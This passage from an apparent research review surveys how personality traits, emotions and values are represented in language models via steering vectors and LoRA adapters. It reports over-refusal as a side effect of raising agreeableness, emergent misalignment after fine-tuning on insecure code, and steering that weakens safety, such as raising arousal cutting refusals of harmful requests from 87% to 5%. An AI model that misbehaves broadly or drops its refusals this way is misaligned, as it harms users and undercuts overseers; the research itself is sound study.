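- **Steerable:** B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, with scores tending to rise with strength in at least one layer.
- **Intractable:** B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or the model does not produce usable examples for extracting a vector.

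| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 6 |

Most of the natural traits are ones a developer would want. All nine agent traits were natural in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the therapist traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. Six of the seven desirable traits were natural in both models, and none of the undesirable ones was. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or unwelcome styles, such as hyperbole in both models and impoliteness in Qwen3-8B.

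A trait may be labelled "natural" partly because it starts near the maximum score, since a trait that starts at 95 cannot gain 10 points. The exact counts also depend on the threshold for Δ. Moving it up or down by 5 points changed the labels of up to 10 traits per model, while moving the threshold for B by the same amount changed none.

### All pairs of 19 traits

Zeng and colleagues then steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits, adding both vectors at layer 20 with strength 2.5. They measured how far each trait's score in the pair fell below its highest score when steered alone. A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither falls by more than 20 points. It is dominant if one trait stays at 50 or above while the other falls by more than 20 points, and destructive if both fall by more than 20. The last two definitions overlap. For example, a pair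 would meet both if one trait fell from 95 to 60 and the other from 90 to 30.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 48 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 | 120 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 | 171 |

Every destructive pair combined two steerable traits. Many of these pairs involved hostile traits, and some traits that seem to belong together, such as "angry" and "evil", suppressed each other. Pairs that worked well included agreeableness with conscientiousness.

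Zeng and colleagues interpret natural traits as anchors that stop a combination from collapsing. A simpler explanation is that the model shows a natural trait even without that trait's vector. If the model stays conscientious when steered only towards hyperbole, its conscientiousness under both vectors is little evidence of how the vectors interact. Comparing the effect of each pair with the effect of each vector alone on the other trait would settle this.

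The result also rests on only three natural traits. There are 969 ways to choose 3 traits out of 19, so a test that shuffled the "natural" labels among the traits could not give a p-value below about 0.001. That would still be fairly strong evidence for these traits in this model, but much weaker than 171 independent pairs could provide. The pairs are not independent, because each trait appears in 18 of them.

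Cosines alone could not have revealed this pattern. The average cosine was 0.13 for constructive pairs, −0.02 for dominant pairs and 0.24 for destructive pairs. If the effects were linear, combining two equally strong vectors with a cosine of 0.24 would raise each trait's reading 24% more than using that trait's vector alone. Instead, both traits in the destructive pairs were weaker together than alone. The theorem by Ma and colleagues also gives no reason to expect the highest average cosine among destructive pairs, although it covers vectors of any strength and this experiment used only one strength.

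A cosine also doesn't measure how strongly the model shows a trait before steering. Two pairs of trait vectors could have the same cosine even if the model already showed a trait from one pair and neither trait from the other.

Some of the collapse may come from pushing too hard. Two equally long vectors with a cosine of c add up to a vector √(2 + 2c) times as long as each. That is 1.57 times for a cosine of 0.24, 1.50 times for 0.13 and 1.40 times for −0.02. Destructive pairs would therefore tend to receive the largest total push, which can make an answer incoherent and so lose both traits. But the differences in length are small, so they probably explain only part of the result. Zeng and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, which would have shown how much damage any large push does.

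### Judges and model families

Steering provides causal evidence that comparing directions cannot, but most experiments use another language model to measure the effect. If that judge associates certain traits with each other, it can distort the measurement, just as it can distort the extraction of vectors. For example, if the judge rates nervous answers as careless, steering a model towards nervousness will appear to increase carelessness even when it doesn't.

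The studies checked their judges to different extents. For *PERSONA*, three experts rated 200 answers, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.91 on average. In the study by Ong and colleagues, two judge models agreed closely (0.93), but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of fifteen main behaviours. Zeng and colleagues used one of the models they were testing, gpt-oss-20b, as the judge and compared it with another judge on only three traits. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) adds that a judge may score exaggerated answers higher than subtle, realistic ones.

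Some behaviour can be measured without a judge. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, steering towards altruism made a model share or offer more money in economic games. Steering away from altruism had weaker and more variable effects, and the researchers suggest that altruism and selfishness may have separate directions. If so, the effect of pushing a trait down cannot be inferred from the effect of pushing it up.

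Most of these experiments used Qwen, Llama or Gemma models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the test of all 171 pairs used only Qwen3-8B. Of the 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in that model but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. Seven traits form 21 pairs, so if both traits in a destructive pair are always steerable, gpt-oss-20b could have at most 21 destructive pairs, about half as many as Qwen3-8B had.

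## Evidence from training models to have a trait

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text, but not its weights. A developer can instead build a trait into the weights by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. Researchers can compare the weight changes produced by fine-tuning for different traits, such as kindness and generosity, much as they compare trait directions.

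### From a trained trait to a vector

The simplest way to isolate the change is subtraction. For *Personality Vector* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model for each Big Five trait and subtracted the original weights from the new ones:

v = θ_trained − θ_original

Here θ is the list of all the model's weights, so v has one coordinate per weight, often billions. The researchers then merged v into other models, using a coefficient to control how strongly the trait shows.

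The larger studies use adapters. A weight matrix W turns an input h into Wh. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

ΔW = sBA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and s is a fixed scale. If W has 2,560 rows and columns, it contains 6.6 million numbers, while B and A with r = 64 contain about 328,000. To compare two traits, a researcher computes the cosine between their corrections, with every entry of every weight matrix as a coordinate. Nobody has to build the full corrections for this, because the dot product for each matrix is

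⟨ΔW_i, ΔW_j⟩ = s² × the sum of all entries of (B_iᵀB_j) ∘ (A_iA_jᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies two tables entry by entry. Both tables are only r by r.

Two corrections can be at right angles and still have the same effect on some inputs. For example, if ΔW₁ = uaᵀ and ΔW₂ = ubᵀ, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), their inner product is (u·u)(a·b) = 0, but both add u to the output for the input (1, 1). Something similar happens in practice because A is initialised randomly. Four versions of persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n plus*, an adapter that raises neuroticism in Llama 3.1 8B, were trained with different random seeds and had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.12. Researchers who want to compare traits therefore start every adapter from the same random A.

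### One flaw, several bad traits

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. After OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on code with deliberate security flaws, it gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found it under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

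"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used sparse autoencoders to compare activations before and after fine-tuning, and found several features that correspond to misaligned personas. A "toxic persona" feature most strongly controlled emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more broadly. The same feature could predict whether a model would become misaligned in this way. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

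A shared component in the directions for bad traits would explain this spreading, because training on one bad trait would then push the model towards the others. The spreading also resembles how people judge character, as when someone who learns that a programmer hides security flaws in other people's software expects that programmer to be dishonest elsewhere. Both explanations could be true, since a shared component may be how a model stores that expectation.

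### Ten adapters and a control

Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, trained two adapters for each Big Five trait, one to raise it and one to lower it. They began with a constitution, a short description of a character who is high or low in one trait and does not vary on the other four. A second model, the teacher, wrote two answers to every prompt, one that fits the constitution and one to reject. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains an adapter on such pairs by reducing the loss

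L = −log σ(β[Δ(y₊) − Δ(y₋)])

Here y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, and Δ(y) is how much the log-probability of answer y has risen since training began. The logistic function σ is S-shaped and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer's log-probability rises more than the rejected one's. In a second stage, the model trained on its own reflections and conversations in character.

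In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the ten adapters changed its own trait the most, but the other traits changed too. Multiplying an adapter by a larger number strengthened its effect, and multiplying it by −1 reversed the effect. The effects of combined adapters were roughly additive. Adding the adapter that lowers conscientiousness to the one that raises extraversion left each of those traits close to the level its own adapter had produced alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

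Some side effects matter for safety. Lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests, even though the constitution's definition of agreeableness included compliance as well as altruism. Raising agreeableness made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Raising conscientiousness as well kept much of the benefit with few extra refusals. An adapter that lowers neuroticism made Gemma 3 27B show less frustration on puzzles with no solution.

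Baines and colleagues also trained a control adapter in the same way, using a constitution containing the instruction not to vary on any of the five traits. This control had large effects of its own. In one test, they measured how often the model apologised when a user wrongly objected to its answer. The control changed this rate almost as much as the adapter that raises agreeableness did. Without the control, the whole change would have seemed to be due to agreeableness. The cause of the control's effects is unclear, because an instruction to be average in everything may itself change a model's personality, and so may any training on conversations in character.

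The adapters' weights also reflect both the trait and the training. Every raising adapter had a negative cosine with the lowering adapter for the same trait, as opposites should, but some adapters for different traits were also quite similar. The researchers ran PCA on eleven points, the ten adapters and the original model, which sits at zero. On each of the first four components, the raising and lowering adapters for a trait were on opposite sides of the original model. The tenth and last component separated the original model from all ten adapters.

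Coming last does not mean that this common component is small. If ten of the eleven points share a component of length L and the eleventh lacks it, the variance along that component is

L² × (10/11) × (1/11) = 0.083L²

If five adapters had +L and the other five −L, the variance would be 0.91L², eleven times as much. PCA can therefore rank a component last even when it makes up a substantial part of every adapter. Baines and colleagues tried to improve the adapters by moving them along the last component, but the adapters lost their traits.

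### Four factors in one assistant's conversations

The Big Five describe differences between people, and an assistant's behaviour may vary along other dimensions. To find out, Baines and colleagues generated 2,500 conversations between Llama 3.1 8B and simulated users, each with one of 25 character types and one of 100 scripts. After each 15-turn conversation, the researchers asked the model 72 two-choice questions, one at a time. They factor-analysed the answers with a rotation that allows factors to correlate.

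Four factors emerged, which the researchers named Tone, Initiative, Didacticism (a tendency to teach) and Epistemic Caution. Answers to the questions within each factor were reasonably consistent, with Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this consistency, between 0.72 and 0.87. The factors partly reappeared in other models, and also when Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions about the same conversations. The Qwen result makes it less likely that the factors only reflect how Llama tends to answer questionnaires.

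These factors do not conflict with the Big Five maps, because the cases are different. Here each case is a conversation with the same assistant, so the factors describe how its manner changes with the user and the situation. A person's tone also varies between conversations without a change of personality. The factors also depend on the list of 72 questions, just as factors in studies of people depend on the list of adjectives.

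The researchers then trained adapters for Initiative, the factor that explained the most variance. The adapter trained to raise Initiative worked, while the one trained to lower it had a weaker and less specific effect. Both reduced Epistemic Caution. Since they push Initiative in opposite directions, the change in Initiative cannot explain this side effect. It may be another effect common to all training of this kind.

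### One adapter for each of 134 adjectives

Ten adapters are too few for a factor analysis. A project called persona-curvature trained 134 on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Its main account, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (persona-curvature wiki, 2026), is a draft dated 8 September 2026, with some results still pending. Claude compiled the rest of the wiki from the project's files. The findings below come from this draft and working record rather than a published paper, though the adapters are public.

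Of the 134 adjectives, 100 are Goldberg's standard markers for the Big Five, with 20 for each trait. The other 34 come from a larger list of trait words. For each adjective, a teacher model wrote a constitution and then two answers to each of 445 prompts, one from a character with the trait and one from a character at the opposite end of that trait. All the adapters used the same prompts and started from the same random A matrix. Most of the analysis covers only the DPO stage.

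Pairs of adapters for markers at the same end of a Big Five trait had an average cosine of 0.24, compared with −0.08 for pairs at opposite ends. The researchers subtracted the average adapter from each one and extracted five factors. The table shows the congruence of each factor with an idealised Big Five trait, in which the trait's markers are +1 or −1 and every other word is 0.

| Factor | Closest trait | Congruence | Next closest |
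|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination | Openness | 0.68 | Conscientiousness, −0.14 |
| Warmth | Agreeableness | 0.66 | Emotional stability, 0.15 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | 0.57 | Openness, 0.21 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | 0.54 | Emotional stability, −0.35 |
| Fearful withdrawal (reversed) | Emotional stability | 0.41 | Extraversion, 0.34 |

Each factor matches a different trait, but none comes near 0.85, the usual threshold for a fair match. The idealised traits set a high bar, because real adjectives rarely belong to one trait alone. For example, a factor with loadings of 0.6 on its own 20 markers and 0.3 on the other 80 has a congruence of

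(20 × 0.6) / √(20 × (20 × 0.6² + 80 × 0.3²)) = 0.71

A congruence around 0.7 can therefore describe a factor that is clearly about one trait but has a good deal of other content.

Fearful withdrawal and Arousal both mix emotional stability with extraversion. Rotating the two idealised traits would improve the match, but not enough. The idealised traits share no markers, so the highest congruence any blend of them could reach is √(0.41² + 0.34²) = 0.53 with Fearful withdrawal and 0.64 with Arousal. The markers for emotional stability are also unbalanced, with 6 for the stable end and 14 for the unstable end.

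The researchers chose five factors so that they could compare the result with the Big Five. A common way to choose the number is parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variance than those from random data with the same number of variables and cases. Adapters have no equivalent of survey respondents, so the number of cases is somewhat arbitrary. According to *Explore the chart* on the project's companion site, Personality in weight space, parallel analysis keeps nine factors with an assumed 1,528 cases and five with 150.

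The arrangement of the adapters relative to one another does not depend on the random starting point, although the individual vectors largely do. When the researchers retrained 40 adapters from a different A, the old and new adapters for the same trait had an average cosine of only 0.018, about the 0.025 (64/2,560) expected for two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 2,560-dimensional space. Yet each new adapter was closer to the old one for its own trait than to the old one for any of the other 133 traits, and the cosines among the new adapters correlated at 0.997 with those among the old ones.

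### What the controls rule out

Two sets of control adapters, with 100 in each, test where the factors come from. For the first set, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs. At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

∇L = −(β/2)(∇log p(y₊) − ∇log p(y₋))

Swapping the answers in a pair reverses the direction in which it pushes the trait, so the pairs push the trait up as often as down. The prompts, the answers and the training procedure stay the same. The persona-curvature wiki's *Factor analysis of the null arms* (2026) reports that parallel analysis found no factors in these adapters, under the same assumption of 1,528 cases. The adapters were almost all at right angles to one another, with a participation ratio of about 99 out of a possible 100. The shared prompts, the common starting point and the factor analysis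 evidently do not produce five factors by themselves.

For the second set, the researchers trained each adjective's adapter on all the data for a different adjective, so the adapter called "active" was trained on the data for "thrifty". Parallel analysis kept eight factors, but the best congruence with any Big Five trait was only 0.24. When the researchers relabelled each adapter by the data it was trained on, the set's five-factor solution matched the original at 0.98 or better.

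This second result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers were largely repeating the original training under different names. The new adapters had the same data and starting point as the originals, and an adapter's name plays no part in its training. The result still confirms that the analysis does not rely on the names to produce a match with the Big Five.

The first round of controls also had a flaw, because those adapters were trained with a slightly different loss from the originals. The persona-curvature wiki's *The null control arms* reports that retraining them with the right loss barely changed the main results. Some small effects remain unexplained. In the second set, for instance, markers at the same end of a trait were still slightly more alike than markers at opposite ends (p = 0.02). The gap was less than a tenth of the one in the real adapters, and with roughly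 36 tests in the original comparison, one or two such results would be likely by chance.

### An earlier sweep and its good–bad axis

In August 2026 the same project had trained adapters for the 100 Big Five markers on Qwen2.5-3B. The persona-curvature wiki's *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* reports that the first principal component explained 22.8% of the variance. It ran from "steady", "careful" and "helpful" to "sloppy", "careless" and "unintelligent", so it looked like a general judgement of good or bad. It was most strongly linked to conscientiousness and openness, and less strongly to agreeableness.

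In a factor analysis, the first factor before rotation had a congruence of 0.82 with an idealised good–bad dimension. After a rotation that allows correlated factors, the highest congruence with that dimension was 0.57. Even a pure Big Five factor would score 1/√5 = 0.45, because the good–bad dimension is the sum of all five traits. The rotated factors matched the Big Five at 0.70 to 0.82, better than those in the later project. The good–bad axis and the five factors describe the same adapters in two ways. PCA puts what correlated traits share into PC1, while this kind of rotation divides it among them.

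The good–bad axis nevertheless affected behaviour. Pushing the model's weights towards the bad end by four times the length of a typical adapter lowered a judge's alignment score from 8.0 to 5.1, and 12% of the answers were misaligned but still coherent. A push of equal length in a control direction left the score at 7.8 and produced no such answers. Doubling the push along the good–bad axis made the text incoherent, while the control direction did so only at four times that doubled strength. The axis therefore seems to involve competence as well as values. None of the five rotated factors had the same effect alone.

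The 134-adapter project found a different first axis. Its PC1 accounts for 12.5% of the variance and runs from "pleasant", "sympathetic" and "unsystematic" to "cold" and "insensitive". Rotating the warmth and competence axes by 45 degrees gives a similar axis, from warm but unintellectual to intellectual but cold. PC2 is nearly as large, at 11.0%. When two components have almost the same variance, a small change in the data can rotate them a long way within their shared plane. The two projects' results may therefore match more closely in the plane than in the individual axes, though differences in model and training could also explain the different first axis.

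### Structure in the training text

The controls don't show whether the structure comes from Qwen or from the text it was trained on. Psychologists derived the Big Five from how people use English adjectives. The teacher model learned English from people, and it wrote every constitution and answer from one of those adjectives. It could have written similar answers for "kind" and "generous" simply because it treats the words as related. Similar training data would then have produced similar adapters in almost any model.

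The researchers tested this on the earlier set. They converted each trait's training answers to vectors with a small text-embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. For each trait, they subtracted the average vector of the rejected answers from that of the preferred answers. They then ran the same factor analysis on these differences as on the adapters.

| Trait | Congruence, adapters | Congruence, training text |
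|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Agreeableness | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Emotional stability | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Openness | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The text matched the Big Five almost as well as the adapters did, and the two trait-relation matrices correlated at 0.91. Adapters trained on the same answers for a different model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 0.74. The subtraction was essential because nearly all the answers sound like a helpful assistant. Without it, even answers for opposite traits had an average cosine of 0.79.

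A text-embedding model is also a neural network that learned from human writing, so this test does not compare Qwen with raw text. Both models could arrange traits in a human-like way because both learned how people use trait words. The test shows that one can find the structure in the training data without using Qwen, so the structure is weak evidence about how Qwen itself represents personality. The later project uses a different model and recipe, so the exact figures may not carry over, but its data came from the same kind of source and the same explanation could apply.

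Researchers could separate the model's contribution from that of the training text by training adapters on text that wasn't generated by prompting a model with a trait word, such as the letters or dialogue of people whose traits others have rated. If the adapters matched those ratings better than embeddings of the same text did, the model would have contributed something of its own.

### Trained weights and prompted activations

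The 134-adapter project also compared training with prompting. The researchers gave the original Qwen3.5-4B each constitution as a system prompt, averaged its activations over answers to 64 questions, and subtracted its average activations without a system prompt. This produced 134 activation vectors from a model that had not been trained on any of the traits.

At layer 16, which the researchers had chosen in advance, the cosines among these vectors correlated at 0.70 with the cosines among the adapters' weight changes. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.775, at layer 19, according to the persona-curvature wiki's *Activation space*. The researchers first subtracted the average activation vector, so the match cannot come from the change that every constitution causes. They also compared the traits' positions on the five factors. After a Procrustes rotation, the positions in one space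 explained 74% of the variance in the other, compared with 4% after shuffling the traits. The factors also corresponded one to one without rotation, with correlations of 0.92 for Warmth and 0.81 to 0.83 for the rest.

Training and prompting also shifted the activations by about the same distance and in related directions. The two shifts had an average cosine of 0.60 for the same trait and 0.34 for different traits. An adapter alone produced 0.70 times the shift along the trait that the prompt alone did. Combining the adapter with its own constitution produced 1.18 times the prompt-only shift, less than the 1.70 expected if the two effects added up.

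This agreement is good evidence that the structure is not specific to weight changes. It does not show that the model would arrange the traits this way without the teacher's descriptions, because the prompts and the training data are both based on the same constitutions. If the constitutions for "kind" and "generous" share phrases, both methods will bring the two traits closer together. The 64 questions also came from the prompts used in training.

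In a smaller test, the researchers used their own recipe to train new adapters from the ten constitutions that Baines and colleagues had written for high and low levels of the Big Five. Each adapter was closest to an adjective that fit its trait. For example, the one for high agreeableness was closest to "agreeable", and the one for low neuroticism was closest to "imperturbable". The nearest adjective was still 55 to 70 degrees away, so each adapter overlaps with its nearest adjective but also differs from it substantially.

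### From weight changes to behaviour

An adapter's position among the others predicts some behaviour. On TRAIT, a test with 1,600 questions about how to act in particular situations, the models' agreeableness scores correlated at 0.82 with their adapters' positions on Warmth. A standard 44-item Big Five questionnaire was much less useful, because Qwen tended to agree with almost every statement. That tendency correlated at 0.72 with the neuroticism scores.

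Weight changes also offer a way to predict what new training data will do. If g is the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the weights, a small step of size ε along a unit direction u changes that log-probability by about

ε(g·u)

The weight change u makes answers with a large g·u more likely, and training on those answers should move the weights towards u. The researchers computed g·u for 40 pairs from each trait's data against all 134 adapters. Each trait's data scored highest with its own adapter, as expected, since the adapter had trained on that data. The runner-up adapters belonged to the same end of the same Big Five trait 42% of the time, compared with 12% by chance, so data for one trait also tends to push the weights towards related traits.

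Moving the weights along the five factors changed the matching behaviour, but unevenly. Moving them down the Competence factor lowered the Competence score by 3.5 points on a seven-point scale, while an equal move up raised it by only 0.7. The model already scored 5.7 for conscientiousness, which leaves little room for an increase. Moving the weights down any of the five factors also lowered both conscientiousness and intellect.

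Combinations were less predictable here than in *Persona Cartography*. The researchers tested ten mixtures of Big Five directions, each direction being an average of adjective adapters, and compared the results with the sum of the separate effects. The typical error was 53% of the predicted change, about two and a half times what noise in the judge would produce. The two studies used different models and different kinds of adapter, as Baines and colleagues trained one adapter for each end of a whole trait. *Personality in weight space* also reports that about 59% of the answers hit a length limit and stopped mid-sentence, which weakens the measurements. Testing the ten retrained Big Five adapters in pairs, with longer answers, would show whether the effects fail to add up because of Qwen3.5-4B or because the adjective adapters were averaged.

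## Do emotions and values show similar structure?

A model that organises personality traits along a few broad axes may organise other ideas about people in a similar way. Emotions and values are good test cases because psychologists have mapped in detail how people relate them. Researchers have found an axis running from pleasant to unpleasant emotions in more than a dozen models. There is less evidence on values, and it is partly contradictory.

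### Valence and arousal

The best-known map of emotions has two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm the person is. In 1980 the psychologist James Russell arranged emotions in a circle around these two axes. Excitement is pleasant and activated, serenity pleasant and calm, fear unpleasant and activated, and gloom unpleasant and calm. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* that the two dimensions describe a continuous feeling that underlies the named emotions. For example, a pleasant, activated state becomes excitement once a person attributes it to an unexpected gift.

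In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this map inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics without naming the emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged Claude's activations over that emotion's stories, from the 50th token onwards, and subtracted the average for all 171 emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary when the model reads neutral dialogues. Unlike most trait vectors, these compare each emotion with the average emotion rather than with an opposite.

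*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports that the first two principal components in Claude explained about 27% and 14% of the variance. For the 45 emotions with human ratings from a 1977 study, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

### Replications in other models

Hollowell repeated the analysis in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using new stories written by Claude. PC1 explained 26.7% of the variance and correlated with valence at 0.72, while PC2 explained 13.4% and correlated with arousal at 0.67. Each component had little correlation with the other rating. The 95% confidence interval for the valence correlation ran from 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference from Claude's valence correlation could be due to the small number of rated emotions. The base model had no post-training,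 so its emotion map must come from pretraining, but the map still reflects how Claude writes about emotions because Claude wrote the stories.

Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated, because it was a distinct second axis only under some conditions. In a PCA of the 45 rated emotions alone, arousal no longer lined up with PC2. In the first 27 of the model's 46 layers, arousal's correlation with PC2 changed sign several times. PC3 explains almost as much variance as PC2 (11.6%), so the two are easy to mix up.

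Part of the valence axis is already present in the embedding table, which gives each token the same starting numbers in every context. Vectors built from these numbers alone correlated with valence at 0.48 but with arousal at only 0.18. Arousal seems to depend more on information that later layers add from the context.

The replication also tested ordinary text. In 723 documents that strongly activated the vectors, emotions with similar directions tended to be active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.907 across all pairs. Much of this match follows from arithmetic. If activations have covariance matrix Σ, the readings along two directions u and v correlate at

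uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

If activations varied equally in every direction, this would be exactly the cosine between u and v, whatever the text was about.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extended the analysis to six Gemma 2 models and found the valence axis in all of them.

| Gemma 2 model | Variance on PC1 | PC1 and valence | PC2 and arousal |
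|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 0.711 | 0.499 |
| 2B instruction-tuned | 31.9% | 0.764 | 0.363 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 0.715 | 0.577 |
| 9B instruction-tuned | 29.2% | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| 27B instruction-tuned | 27.3% | 0.772 | 0.578 |

Instruction tuning raised the valence correlation and lowered the arousal correlation at every size, but the changes were all smaller than the thresholds set in advance. Arousal appears to become clearer in larger models, but this depends on which layer is used. Moving up one layer in the 2B base model raises its arousal correlation from 0.499 to 0.656, nearly the value for the 27B base model.

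The six models also arrange the emotions very similarly. For each of the 15 pairs of models, Hollowell rotated and rescaled one model's vectors to fit the other's, using four-fifths of the emotions, and then predicted the rest. Of 2,565 predictions, all but one were closest to the right emotion. However, the models were all given the same stories. When the two models in a pair were given stories on different topics, a simple comparison of the stories' words matched emotions as well as the fitted vectors did, with about 88% correct. The vectors could therefore match across models even if they only reflected which words each emotion's stories use.

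The choice of stories also affects the results for arousal. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two instruction-tuned models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each read stories written by both. The highest valence correlations were 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, but these come from the best of more than 30 layers in each model, so they overstate the typical match. Arousal correlations reached 0.41 to 0.45 with Gemma's stories but no more than 0.21 with Apertus's, whichever model was reading. Apertus's stories may vary less in emotional intensity.

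PC1 also tracked valence at different depths in the two models. In Apertus, PC1 barely correlated with valence in the first half of the layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked early, and when Apertus had written the stories, it fell close to zero by layer 18. The overall arrangement of emotions hardly changed at that point, so Gemma probably still represented valence along other directions.

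### A circle or a V?

Sun and colleagues used Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. They subtracted the average activation for neutral comments from the average for each emotion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between PC1 and valence reached 0.89, but no component had a correlation with arousal above 0.54. The shorter list of emotions probably explains most of the disagreement with the Gemma result. When Hollowell reran the PCA on random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between PC2 and arousal fell to 0.43.

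Sun's team then fitted valence and arousal axes as weighted sums of several components, using Llama's ratings of the 27 emotions. The fitted axes correlated with those ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but a good fit is expected on the same emotions used for fitting. The axes' correlations with people's ratings of 44,728 single words were at most 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal.

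Plotted on these axes, the emotions form a rough circle, with joy and gratitude opposite sadness and grief. The researchers measured how circular the layout is by dividing the points' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. The ratio was 4.1 in Llama 3.1 8B, 3.1 in Qwen3-8B and 2.8 in Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc of radius R have an average distance of 2R/3 and a standard deviation of R/√18, which gives a ratio of

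(2/3) × √18 = 2.8

By this ratio, the layout in Qwen3-14B is no more ring-shaped than a filled disc, though the emotions may still follow the expected order around the centre.

Other psychologists draw the map as a V. Neutral feelings lie at the bottom, and arousal rises along one arm as feelings become more pleasant and along the other as they become more unpleasant. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) found this shape in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They trained a classifier to distinguish each pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between the two. The resulting two-dimensional map matched human ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of Llama's 80.

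A distance measure with an upper limit can produce a V even if the emotions lie along a straight line in the model. If a classifier can perfectly separate sad, neutral and happy comments from one another, all three distances reach the limit, so the emotions form a triangle with "neutral" at one corner. The main findings also held when Choi and Weber used cosine distance, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

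The same limit affects the number of dimensions. The average accuracy in Gemma was above 90%, which leaves little room for the distances between emotions to differ. Twenty equally distant points have a participation ratio of 19, and Gemma's 20 emotions had a ratio of about 17. Part of this high dimensionality therefore probably comes from how the distances were measured.

Steering gives some support to the idea behind the V. Sun and colleagues pushed Llama along the valence axis and used a separate model, trained to rate the emotional tone of text, to score the output on a five-point scale. Pushing toward pleasant raised the valence score by 0.75 points, and pushing toward unpleasant lowered it by 0.73. Both pushes also raised arousal, by 0.49 and 0.22 points respectively. Pushing arousal up raised its score by 0.50 points with almost no change in valence, while pushing it down lowered the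 score by only 0.16.

Steering also changed behaviour that has no obvious link to emotion. Raising arousal reduced refusals from 87% to 5% on a test of harmful requests, while random directions had no systematic effect. The researchers suggest that words typical of refusing, such as "sorry", are in a different part of the map from words typical of complying, such as "sure".

### Emotions in text and images

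Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, tested models that read both text and images. They extracted vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from three sets of stories, two sets of real faces, artificial portraits and artificial scenes. PC1 matched human valence fairly consistently across these sources, but how well PC2 matched arousal varied widely. The similarities among the six emotions varied more between sources than between models.

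Text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet adding a text vector while a model processed a face changed its interpretation about as much as adding an image vector did. In one model, steering changed the predicted emotion for 47% of the faces on average, but the predicted gender for only 2%. The cosine between two directions therefore doesn't always indicate how similar their effects are. Trait directions with a high cosine can also have different effects.

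### Schwartz's circle of values

Values, in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, are broad goals that guide people's choices across situations. The original theory has ten, which Schwartz arranged in a circle with four regions:

- **Openness to change:** self-direction and stimulation.
- **Self-enhancement:** achievement and power, with hedonism on the border with openness to change.
- **Conservation:** security, conformity and tradition.
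- **Self-transcendence:** benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

Neighbouring values are compatible, so people who care about achievement also tend to care about power. Values on opposite sides conflict, as self-direction does with conformity. If n values are equally spaced around the circle, two values that are k steps apart should have a similarity of

T = cos(360° × k/n)

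In a PCA of vectors with exactly these similarities, two components would each explain half the variance. But in Claude and Gemma, the first emotion component explains about twice as much variance as the second, and together they explain only about 40%.

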